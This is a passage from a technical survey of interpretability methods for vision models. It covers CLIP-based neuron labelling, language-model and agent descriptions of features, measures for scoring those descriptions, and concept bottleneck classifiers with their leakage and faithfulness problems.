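1. Embed the $N$ images and $M$ words with CLIP and compute the dot product of every image with every word. This gives a matrix with $N$ rows and $M$ columns.
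2. Run the same images through the network being explained and record the neuron's activation on each one.
3. Compare the $N$ activations with each column of the matrix, and label the neuron with the word whose column matches best.

Here is an invented example with four photographs and three words:

| Photograph | Neuron's activation | "duck" | "water" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a pond | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
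| Duck on grass | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Gull on sand | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Boat on a lake | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The photograph that activates the neuron most is closest to "duck", but only the "water" column has high values for both photographs that activate the neuron and low values for the other two.

The choice of matching function makes a large difference. Cosine similarity works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The best function Oikarinen and Weng found scores a word $t$ as

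$$\sum_x \log\big[1 + q_x\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $q_x$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs among the neuron's top images, and $p(t \mid x)$ is how well the word fits the image according to CLIP. An image with $q_x = 0$ adds nothing. The last term, whose strength is set by $\lambda$, favours words that do not fit every image.

CLIP-Dissect labelled all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in 4 minutes. Oikarinen and Weng measured its accuracy on the output neurons of a scene classifier, where the right label is the class name. Using Broden's images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of 267 neurons, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, which also used the pixel labels. Hidden neurons have no official labels to check against, but the descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of the 500 that Oikarinen and Weng examined.

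### Putting CLIP's own embeddings into words

CLIP's image embeddings are already in the same space as its word embeddings, so one can describe them without recording any activations. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, write each image embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings. This is sparse coding with a fixed dictionary, made up of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, after removing near-duplicates. If the columns of $C$ are the word embeddings and $z$ is the image embedding, SpLiCE looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

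$$\lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

The second term keeps most weights at zero, which typically leaves 5 to 20 words per image. The weights can't be negative, because it is unclear what a negative weight on "tiger" would describe. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding.

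Embeddings rebuilt from these words kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, but their cosine similarity to the original embeddings was often no higher than that of embeddings rebuilt from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because CLIP also encodes things unrelated to meaning. As with sparse autoencoders, a head may depend on the part of the embedding that the reconstruction misses, so a list of words that describes the image well may still explain the head's prediction poorly.

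SpLiCE is useful for examining whole datasets. In CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". Bhalla and colleagues then looked through the class and found that at least 70 of its 600 images showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. When they set the weights for glasses to zero in another experiment, on celebrity photographs, accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

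### Describing CLIP's attention heads

Each attention layer in a vision transformer consists of several heads, which mix information between image squares in parallel. The layers add their outputs to the class token, so Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, could write CLIP's image embedding as a sum:

$$z = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{l,h} + \text{contributions from everything else}$$

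where $c_{l,h}$ is the direct contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$. Every term lies in the shared image-text space, so one can compare it with sentences.

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over ImageNet images. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, doing this for all non-attention layers lowered zero-shot accuracy from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing all but the last four attention layers also had little effect, which left 64 heads to describe.

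Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. For each head, it finds the sentence whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across images. It removes that direction from both the outputs and the remaining sentences, then repeats the search. One head's list began with a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, which suggests that it specialises in shapes. Other heads specialised in colours, counting or places, but many had no clear role. When the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that 60 sentences could express, and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy was still 72.8%.

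Gandelsman and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions could predict the effect of removing heads. They used the Waterbirds dataset, which places photographs of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. Models often rely on the background, so they misclassify water birds on land and land birds on water. The researchers picked out the heads whose sentence lists seemed to describe locations and replaced those heads' contributions with averages. They then measured zero-shot accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model did worst. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result.

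| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads (best of five tries) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

For ViT-L/14, using the descriptions to choose which heads to remove gave an improvement of 25 points, 15 more than a lucky random choice. For the other encoders, the difference was 5 or 6 points. This is still better evidence than a list of convincing descriptions, because the descriptions correctly predicted what removing the heads would do.

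Reading the lists takes time. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) gives ChatGPT five hand-labelled heads as examples and has it name the common property of each remaining head.

### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can write a description of a feature instead of choosing one from a list. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces the usual procedure for language models to Bills and colleagues, who labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. They showed GPT-4 the texts that activated a neuron most and asked for an explanation. A language model then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,000 neurons (0.3%) had explanations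 that scored 0.8 or higher. A low score may be due to a bad explanation, a neuron with several meanings, or a model that is bad at predicting activations.

More recent work follows much the same steps. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives a model up to five top-activating samples, each an image with text, and asks for a one-sentence description. In a second prompt, it asks which samples in a new set, some activating and some random, fit that description. In early results, adding heatmaps of the model's attention typically raised the F1 score by about 0.2.

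*NeuronScope* (2026) criticises methods that produce one description in a single pass for assuming that one concept dominates each neuron. It instead splits the work of explaining a neuron with several meanings among cooperating agents.

### Agents that run their own experiments

Top-activating images can't show which of their shared properties matters. If they all show ducks on ponds, one needs an image of a duck on grass to find out whether the feature responds to the duck or the water. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that can make such images. A vision-language model, originally GPT-4V, writes short Python programs that retrieve the 15 ImageNet images that activate the feature most, generate new images from text, or edit existing ones. It receives the resulting activations, revises its hypothesis and continues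 until it settles on a description.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three image encoders. MAIA's descriptions predicted the neurons' activations on new images better than descriptions from MILAN, an older captioning model trained on people's descriptions of neurons. They often did about as well as descriptions by human experts using the same tools. But people still had to steer MAIA away from confirmation bias and from drawing conclusions from a few images.

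*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a successor called SAIA. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. If the actual scores don't separate the two groups well enough, SAIA starts another round of experiments. Most runs stop after two to four rounds.

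The team tested SAIA against known answers by building 130 object detectors with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score drops when the background isn't a beach. When the dependencies were strong, a language model judge preferred SAIA's descriptions to those of the other methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The team also built ten detectors with two dependencies each. SAIA found both in 80% of cases when the detector needed both attributes together, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. A version of MAIA with the same tools never found both. SAIA was also applied to existing models, and found that a CLIP encoder recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds.

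It is less clear whether agents do better when standard experiments already provide most of the evidence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of describing parts of language models that human researchers had already studied. In one, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 designed its own experiments, making an average of 14 tool calls per part. In the other, the same model saw the results of a fixed set of experiments and answered once. The two methods did about equally well on six tasks.

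### How a label for dogs can pass on a poodle feature

Suppose a set of 1,000 images contains 100 dogs. Ten of the dogs are poodles, and five of the poodles are black. A feature fires on all the poodles and on no other images. A person shown only the images that activate the feature would approve the label "dog", because it fits every one of them, even though only 10% of the dogs activate the feature. The table compares how common measures score three labels, with an activation of 1 when the feature fires and 0 when it doesn't.

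| Measure | "dog" | "poodle" | "black poodle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firing images that fit the label | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Share of images fitting the label that fire | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 100% | 99.5% |
| AUC, with the label predicting firing | 0.95 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Difference in average activation | 0.10 | 1 | 0.995 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 1 | 0.71 |

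The first measure doesn't distinguish "dog" from "poodle", and the second doesn't distinguish "black poodle" from "poodle". Accuracy is high for all three labels because most images neither fit the label nor activate the feature.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls the first measure recall and the second precision, because it treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires. Papers that treat the neuron as a detector of the concept swap the two names, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

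They proposed two sanity checks for such measures, both starting with the correct concept for a neuron. The missing-labels test removes about half of the concept's positive labels at random, to imitate a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many, to imitate one that is too general. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They tested 18 measures on image and language models, and required the score to fall for over 90% of neurons in every test.

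Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap (intersection over union) and AUPRC passed. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Recall failed the extra-labels test because its score never fell, and AUC fell for only 59% of real neurons. The main cause is that the concepts are rare. When a concept appears in more than a tenth of the inputs, every measure except recall can detect extra labels, but sparse autoencoder features are meant to fire much less often.

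The choice of test images matters as much as the choice of measure. Many studies combine top-activating examples with random ones to save money. A test of "dog" on the ten poodles and ten random other images would include only about one dog of another breed. Ten of the eleven dogs would then activate the feature, and F1 would rise from 0.18 to about 0.95. Correlation also failed the extra-labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled this way. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* computes F1 on a similar mixture, so overly general descriptions may score well there too. Adding near misses, such as other breeds of dog, would help detect such descriptions.

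Tests on generated images have the opposite bias, because they can miss that a label is too narrow. If a feature fires on all dogs but its label is "poodle", generated poodles activate it and unrelated images don't, so the label looks perfect. MAIA's evaluation makes a similar comparison of average activations on generated images. Rott Shaham and colleagues reduce the problem by pooling the image prompts from all the methods they compare, so other breeds generated from one method's prompts can show that another method's label is too narrow. This only works if at least one method's prompts include other breeds.

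### Cost and accuracy

Correlation over all images is a better measure than raters' approval of the top ones, but it takes far more labels. At \$0.004 per judgement, having three people check one description against the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set would cost about \$600. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced this to \$0.72. They showed raters mainly the images likely to affect the result and corrected the calculation for this selection. They also weighed the ratings by the raters' error rate, which was about 13%.

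They then compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet classifiers. These are the average correlations between the human judgements and the neurons' activations:

| Method | How it chooses a description | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits SigLIP's word scores to all activations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches CLIP's word scores to activations | 0.150 | 0.123 |
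| Describe-and-Dissect | Language model describes top images | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | Agent runs experiments | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| INVERT | Searches the dataset's class labels | 0.126 | 0.077 |

MAIA, the most elaborate method, was also expensive. Even with GPT-4o, which was cheaper than the original model, it cost about \$65 per 100 neurons on the ResNet and \$116 on the transformer. At those 2025 prices, labelling an autoencoder with 7,680 features would cost between \$5,000 and \$8,900. The open models that Oikarinen and colleagues tried could not run MAIA properly, partly because they failed to write working code. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) used a compact version of MAIA's instructions written for locally hosted models, with a limit of 25 rounds per feature.

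Oikarinen and colleagues think the language-model methods did worse because they focus on the highest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of those descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. SigLIP also helped choose the images that raters saw, which could conceivably favour Linear Explanations. The ranking may differ for sparse autoencoder features, which tend to have fewer meanings than neurons and may be easier to describe from their top images.

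All the correlations are low, so even the best short description leaves most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. Descriptions that combine several concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", do somewhat better, but they are harder to read and take more work to check. In an automatic evaluation with SigLIP, Linear Explanations' correlation on the transformer rose from 0.30 with one concept to 0.35 with an average of 1.8.

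### The describing model's vocabulary and errors

A common objection is that these methods reveal as much about the describing model as about the feature. The effect is easy to measure when the labels come from a fixed word list. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the same output neurons of an ImageNet classifier from several lists, using the same images each time. They then used a sentence encoder to measure how similar the labels were to the true class names. The average similarity was 0.42 with Broden's concepts, 0.53 with 20,000 common English words and 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names.

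Extending the list can answer this objection. SpLiCE's accuracy on ImageNet improved significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names, which include birds such as the red-breasted merganser. But this requires knowing which words are missing. For an unfamiliar feature, the best warning that the list lacks the right word is a low score for even the top label. This is another reason to avoid measures that reward general words, since a general word could score well and hide the gap.

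Language models don't need a list, but Feldhus and Kopf report that the models' descriptions change with the prompt and the choice of model, and are often too broad. They also suspect that these models are biased towards simple concepts, such as names of cities, over relations such as agreement between subject and verb, and they call for research on the describing models. Using a second describing model from a different family would reveal some of these effects, though two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

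Agents can also rely on prior knowledge instead of evidence. SAIA was less accurate on detectors built with unusual dependencies, such as one that responds to aprons only when men wear them. Li and colleagues suspect that the underlying model's expectations limit the hypotheses it considers, although further rounds of testing still improved its descriptions. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the published analysis for at least one of their tasks and could guess others from superficial cues. Agreement with published explanations is therefore weak evidence that an agent worked out its explanation from experiments.

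The published explanations can be wrong too. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but it attended most strongly to that token in only 42% of 150 new examples. Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether parts of the model are functionally interchangeable, which doesn't require human descriptions.

As with probes, a description of what activates a feature can be correct without explaining how the feature affects the prediction. Feldhus and Kopf consider interventions the most rigorous test of a description, such as when Gandelsman and colleagues removed the location heads, but most automatic measures are still correlational.

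## Building an interpretable classifier on a frozen model

Describing a feature helps explain an existing classifier, but one can also build a classifier that predicts from describable quantities. With a frozen encoder, this takes little compute because only the small part on top needs training.

### Reading and correcting a prediction

A concept bottleneck model on a frozen encoder has three steps:

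1. The encoder turns the image into a representation $z$.
2. A concept layer turns $z$ into $K$ scores, one for each named concept. In the simplest version $c_k = v_k \cdot z$, where $v_k$ is a direction that stands for the concept.
3. A sparse linear classifier computes $y_j = \sum_k w_{jk} c_k + b_j$ for each class $j$ and picks the class with the highest score. Sparse means that most of the weights are zero, so each class depends on only a few concepts.

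Suppose a model gives a photograph of a duck these scores:

| Concept | Score | Weight for "duck" | Weight for "gull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat bill | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| webbed feet | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| white head | 0.7 | 0 | 2 |

With constants of zero, the duck score is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and the gull score is 0.9 + 1.4 = 2.3, so the model predicts "gull". The products explain this prediction, since the white head added 1.4 to the gull score while the bill added only 0.6 to the duck score. If the bill is clearly flat but is in shadow, the user can set its score to 1, which raises the duck score to 3.9 and changes the prediction to "duck".

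A correction like this, called an intervention, repairs one prediction. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intervention doesn't change the evidence the concept layer relies on. The next shaded bill may therefore cause the same error.

Corrections can also leave the scores inconsistent. In an ordinary bottleneck, "dog" stays active when a user sets "animal" to zero. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) represents each concept as a cone in hyperbolic space, a curved space with more room for branching hierarchies. Narrow concepts lie inside the cones of broader ones, and setting a broad concept to zero also switches off everything in its cone. On CIFAR100, this design reached 72.2% accuracy, versus 69.5% for an ordinary bottleneck on the same encoder.

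Most versions train the concept layer first, then fit the classifier to that layer's scores, including any mistakes. If the "flat bill" score actually detects water, the classifier can still learn a useful weight for it. Fitting the classifier to the true concept values prevents it from exploiting such mistakes, but requires knowing those values.

### Where the words and the labels come from

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, using concepts that people had labelled. For CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, that means 112 concepts on 4,800 training images, or more than half a million labels. Foundation models can supply both the list of words and the labels. The best-known versions divide the work differently:

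| Version | Source of the words | Source of the concept labels | What scores a new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc (2023) | A labelled dataset such as Broden, or any list of phrases | People's labels on that other dataset, or CLIP's text embeddings | Directions in the encoder's representation |
| Label-free (2023) | A language model that receives the class names | CLIP's similarity between each training image and each phrase | A layer trained to imitate those similarities |
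| LaBo (2023) | A language model that receives the class names | CLIP's similarities | CLIP itself |
| VLG-CBM (2024) | A language model that receives the class names | Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text | A layer trained on the detector's yes-or-no labels |
| Discover-then-name (2024) | CLIP, which names each feature after training | None, because a sparse autoencoder finds the features | The sparse autoencoder |

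The label-free version can explain an encoder that was never trained on text, because it needs CLIP only during training. LaBo has to run CLIP on every new image. Grounding DINO (an object detector, not one of Meta's DINO encoders) also draws a box around each concept it finds, and VLG-CBM uses these boxes to discard doubtful detections and, optionally, to train on cut-outs that separate a concept from its background. Discover-then-name doesn't let users choose the concepts, so a dermatologist who wants a score for "irregular border" can't ask for one. The other versions let users replace the language model's list with their own, which is often wise because language models sometimes propose concepts that are irrelevant or not visible in an image.

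*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a list of concepts before training anything. For each image, the method takes the 100 concepts with the highest similarity scores, turns the scores into probabilities and computes the entropy. The entropy is 0 if one concept gets all the probability and 4.61 if all 100 get the same. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, GPT-3's concepts averaged 3.66, terms from Roman law 4.50 and random strings of letters 4.57. The gap was much smaller for CUB, where the experts' concepts scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49. The values also depend on the vision-language model, so one can compare lists but can't set a general pass mark.

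### How good the labels are

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three vision-language models with human labels. For a fair comparison, they gave every model the concepts that people had already labelled. The datasets were photographs of celebrities' faces with 39 concepts, computer-generated scenes of simple 3D shapes with 42, and CUB. Labelling an absent concept as present lowers precision, and missing a present one lowers recall.

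| Labelling model | Birds: precision, recall | Faces: precision, recall | Shapes: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53%, 58% | 58%, 65% | 32%, 30% |
| Grounding DINO | 97%, 90% | 56%, 54% | 18%, 64% |
| LLaVA | 92%, 66% | 69%, 67% | 13%, 13% |

Debole and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble with the shapes because the rendered scenes were too unlike their training images, even though concepts like "red" and "sphere" look easiest to a person. How well a model labels one kind of image is therefore a poor guide to how well it will label another. All three labelling models are also old. Larger ones might do better, but Debole and colleagues didn't test them because of the cost of labelling whole training sets.

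Poor labels do not always lower the accuracy of the finished classifier. *Concepts Worth Having*, a follow-up by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), reports both a task score (F1) and a concept score (AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5) for the same designs.

| Model | Birds: task, concepts | Faces: task, concepts | Shapes: task, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert labels | 0.69, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.99 |
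| Label-free | 0.67, 0.45 | 0.99, 0.68 | 0.96, 0.72 |
| LaBo | 0.27, 0.66 | 0.98, 0.66 | 0.76, 0.72 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60, 0.91 | 0.98, 0.62 | 0.49, 0.68 |

The label-free model identified birds almost as well as the model trained on expert labels, although its concept scores were no better than guessing. VLG-CBM had far better bird concepts but was worse at identifying birds. The 2025 paper gives much lower concept scores for some of these models (for example, 0.31 for the label-free model on shapes), probably because it uses a different calculation. The paper still shows the same pattern, and Debole and colleagues concluded that task accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated.

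One reason is leakage, which happens when a concept score carries information about the class that the concept doesn't contain. For example, a score for "young" might also encode the name of a basketball team on someone's shirt, which helps the classifier guess the person's gender.

Debole and colleagues measure leakage by starting with the concepts that should be least useful. They sort the $k$ concepts by how weakly their true values correlate with the class. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one simple classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If $g_\ell$ is the F1 of the classifier that uses the model's scores minus the F1 of the one that uses true values, then

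$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(g_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

Suppose there are two concepts. The true values give an F1 of 0.5 with the first concept and 0.8 with both, while the model's scores give 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2. The largest possible average is $Z$ = 0.35, so the leakage is 0.2 / 0.35 = 0.57.

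On faces, leakage was 0.42 for LaBo, 0.53 for the label-free model and 0.92 for VLG-CBM. The model trained on expert labels also leaked, scoring 0.41, mostly because of "big lips" and "bald". On birds, the three models with machine-made labels scored 0.02 or less, including the label-free model, whose concepts were meaningless. The measure can detect little leakage on birds, because the true concepts are enough to identify the species and the model's scores can hardly improve on them.

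A low leakage score can also mean that the classifier ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares how much a concept's predicted score reveals about the class with how much its true value does. One design scores near zero on this test because it predicts the class from the image rather than from the concepts.

### Why meaningless concepts can classify well

Suppose a representation has two numbers, $(x, y) = (3, 1)$, and two arbitrary "concepts" are defined as $x + y$ and $x - y$. The concept scores are 4 and 2. Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1, so the scores contain the whole representation. If the best classifier computes $2x - y$, which is 5 here, a classifier that sees only the concept scores can match it on every input by adding 0.5 times the first score to 1.5 times the second (0.5 × 4 + 1.5 × 2 = 5). If someone had named the scores "striped" and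 "has a beak", the explanation would be meaningless even though it looked reasonable.

The argument also works for large representations. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider an encoder whose vectors have $d$ numbers but vary along only $m$ directions. One can then write $z = Uq$, where the columns of $U$ are those directions and $q$ holds $m$ coordinates. A matrix $P$ of random numbers produces $K$ concept scores:

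$$c = Pz = PUq$$

If $K$ is at least $m$, it is practically certain that $PU$ loses no information, and its pseudoinverse $(PU)^+$ recovers the coordinates as $q = (PU)^+c$. An ordinary linear head with weights $W$ therefore has the scores

$$Wz = \big[\,W U (PU)^{+}\big]\, c$$

The bracket is another matrix of weights, so a linear classifier on random concepts can copy the original head exactly. If the 768 numbers of a ViT-B/16 representation varied along only 100 directions, 100 random concepts would be enough. Real representations probably lie near a curved surface instead. Enough random scores still approximately preserve distances on that surface, but recovering the representation may take a more complex classifier.

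As Schmalwasser and colleagues added random concepts to a bottleneck on a frozen CLIP encoder, accuracy on CIFAR100 approached that of a head without a bottleneck. Concepts from Broden, GPT-3 and ConceptNet (a database of everyday knowledge) did only marginally better than the same number of random ones. Tapli and colleagues got over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with nonsense concepts such as "yeoxs" and "hboxpfschan", and about the same with concepts from Roman law.

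A classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of whether its concepts are meaningful, which Tapli and colleagues attribute to linearity. If the concept layer and the classifier are both linear, they combine into a single linear head, and the concepts in between are mathematically redundant. A linear concept can still be meaningful. For example, a probe that detects water accurately is linear, and its score means "water" however the classifier uses it. The concept scores therefore have to be checked separately from the classifier's accuracy.

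One can also easily run a random baseline by replacing the concept directions with the same number of random ones and retraining the classifier with the same sparsity penalty. The difference in accuracy shows how much the real concepts add. Strictly limiting the number of concepts per class makes this a better test, because the classifier generally needs a weight on every random score to copy the original head.

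### Shapes with known concepts

To measure the damage directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial pictures of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture. The pictures fall into 36 classes, such as "red striped square", so guessing is right 2.8% of the time. They trained concept layers on labels from different sources and tested each layer twice, first with a classifier trained on the concept scores and then with the true rule that maps concepts to classes.

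| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy of the concepts | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on the task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels on abstract patterns unlike the task's images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

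The trained classifiers were nearly perfect with every source of labels, so their accuracy didn't show whether the scores measured the concepts they were named after. The true rule works only if they do. With Grounding DINO's labels, the rule did barely better than guessing, even though the concepts were 85% accurate. This is probably because any one picture lacks most of the concepts. Grounding DINO rarely detected the ones that were present, but a detector that almost always outputs "absent" is still right most of the time.

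Random errors do little harm because they mostly cancel out. If a labeller gets a random quarter of the labels wrong, the labels for "striped" average 0.75 on striped objects and 0.25 on the rest, which still separates the two groups. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if a labeller reports "boat" wherever there is water, the concept layer learns to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the condition for labels to be harmless. The average of $(\tilde c - c^*)\,z$ over the images has to be zero for every number in the representation $z$, where $\tilde c$ is the machine's label and $c^*$ is the true one. This holds when the labels are right or their errors are unrelated to anything the encoder represents.

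Coloured shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs that CLIP and Grounding DINO learned from, so these figures are better evidence about labelling unfamiliar images than about labelling in general. Grounding DINO's bird labels, for example, were good. But people who need an interpretable classifier often work with unfamiliar images, such as medical scans.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a diagnostic for each way of getting labels. For concepts learned on another dataset, they train a classifier to distinguish that dataset's representations from the task's. If the classifier's error rate is $\varepsilon$, the distance between the datasets is $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors. In their experiments, the correlation between this distance and the concept layer's error was above 0.9. The test is worth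 running because it needs no concept labels for the task.

For machine-made labels, the diagnostic is the correlation between the labelling errors and the numbers in the representation, which requires true labels for at least a sample of images. This diagnostic is much less convincing, because it ranked Grounding DINO as the best labeller (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3) even though Grounding DINO's concepts had failed worst under the true rule. The three values are very close, and the correlation measures how systematic the errors are but not how large, so the size of the errors should be reported with it.

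### Designs that resist leakage

Tapli and colleagues make the concept layer nonlinear by giving it a hidden layer that sets negative values to zero. With this change, replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes by about 25 points, while a linear version was unaffected. To recover some of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, they also train the classifier to imitate an ordinary linear head. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the head itself. Subtracting the 25 points still leaves about 60% accuracy with meaningless concepts, where guessing would give 1%, so a good deal of information must still get through regardless of what the concepts mean. Tapli and colleagues call for further checks for such leakage.

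*Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single layer of concepts with a tree. Each branching point uses its own small set of concepts only to decide which branch to follow. The paper proves that preserving all the classes with random concepts requires more of them in such a tree than in a flat bottleneck, by a factor equal to the number of branching points. If 500 random concepts are enough for a leak in a flat bottleneck, a tree with 20 branching points would need on the order of 10,000.

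*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test for leakage that is easy to apply to other designs. It shuffles the concepts so that they lose their meaning, and a model that depends on that meaning then performs no better than chance. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but the label-free model leaked strongly because its classifier could predict the class from the exact values of the concept scores.

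Blocking leakage doesn't correct wrong labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that a concept layer can be unfaithful or leak, and can have either problem without the other, so it needs to be tested for both.

### A few hundred expert labels

In their 2026 follow-up, Debole and colleagues have people label a small number of images and use the frozen encoder to spread those labels to the rest. Their tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar scores to images with similar embeddings. It also reports more uncertainty for images far from any labelled one. They started with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, asking about the concepts the process was least sure of. These are the concept AUCs with DINOv3 as the encoder:

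| Dataset | Best model with machine-made labels | 340 labelled images | Share of the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.7% |
| Faces | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.4% |
| Skin lesions | 0.57 | 0.92 | 4.8% |
| Birds | 0.91 | 0.94 | 7.0% |

The gain was largest where the vision-language models were weakest. The new scores were also much better calibrated, so a concept with a score of 0.8 was present about 80% of the time. Better calibration helps users decide which scores to correct.

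Much of the benefit comes from the labels, not the Gaussian process. With DINOv3, ordinary linear probes trained on a similar number of labelled images matched or outperformed it on faces and skin lesions. Someone with an afternoon of an expert's time for labelling could therefore start with probes. Task performance also rose, from 0.67 to 0.88 on birds, compared with 0.69 for the model with expert labels on every image. The study didn't measure leakage, so it is unclear how much of that improvement depends on what the concepts mean.

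### Tying concepts to places in the image

A concept score can be correct even when it is based on the wrong part of the image. One model that Yan and colleagues examined correctly detected a cat's leg in a picture, but its attribution map peaked on the background. In their own design, the value of concept $c$ at position $p$ in the image is $e_c(p) = w_c \cdot F(p) + b_c$, where $F(p)$ is the encoder's vector for that position. The concept's score is the average of these values, so mapping them breaks the score down exactly by position.

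Training uses images on which people have outlined the concepts. It rewards positive values inside the outline and penalises them outside. It also makes the vector for the outlined region match its own concept better than other concepts. Finally, it requires that blurring the outlined region lower the score more than blurring another part of the same image. Outlines are not needed after training.

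Yan and colleagues measured how often a window around the map's peak touched the right region. On six datasets, their model beat the best of twelve other bottleneck models by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points, with the largest gap on birds (98.4% compared with 56.2%). It still beat every other model on all six datasets when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and outlines. Removing the three region-based objectives cut the success rate by 35 to 81 points but hardly changed class or concept accuracy, so accurate concept predictions are no evidence that a model's map peaks in the right region.

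The measure is lenient because the window covers about a sixth of a 224-by-224 image and only has to touch the region. A well-placed map doesn't guarantee a correct score either. On birds, the concepts' mean average precision (a summary of precision and recall) was only 32.1%, compared with 31.6% for the best competitor. The model locates the right part of the bird far more reliably than it identifies the part's colour or pattern.

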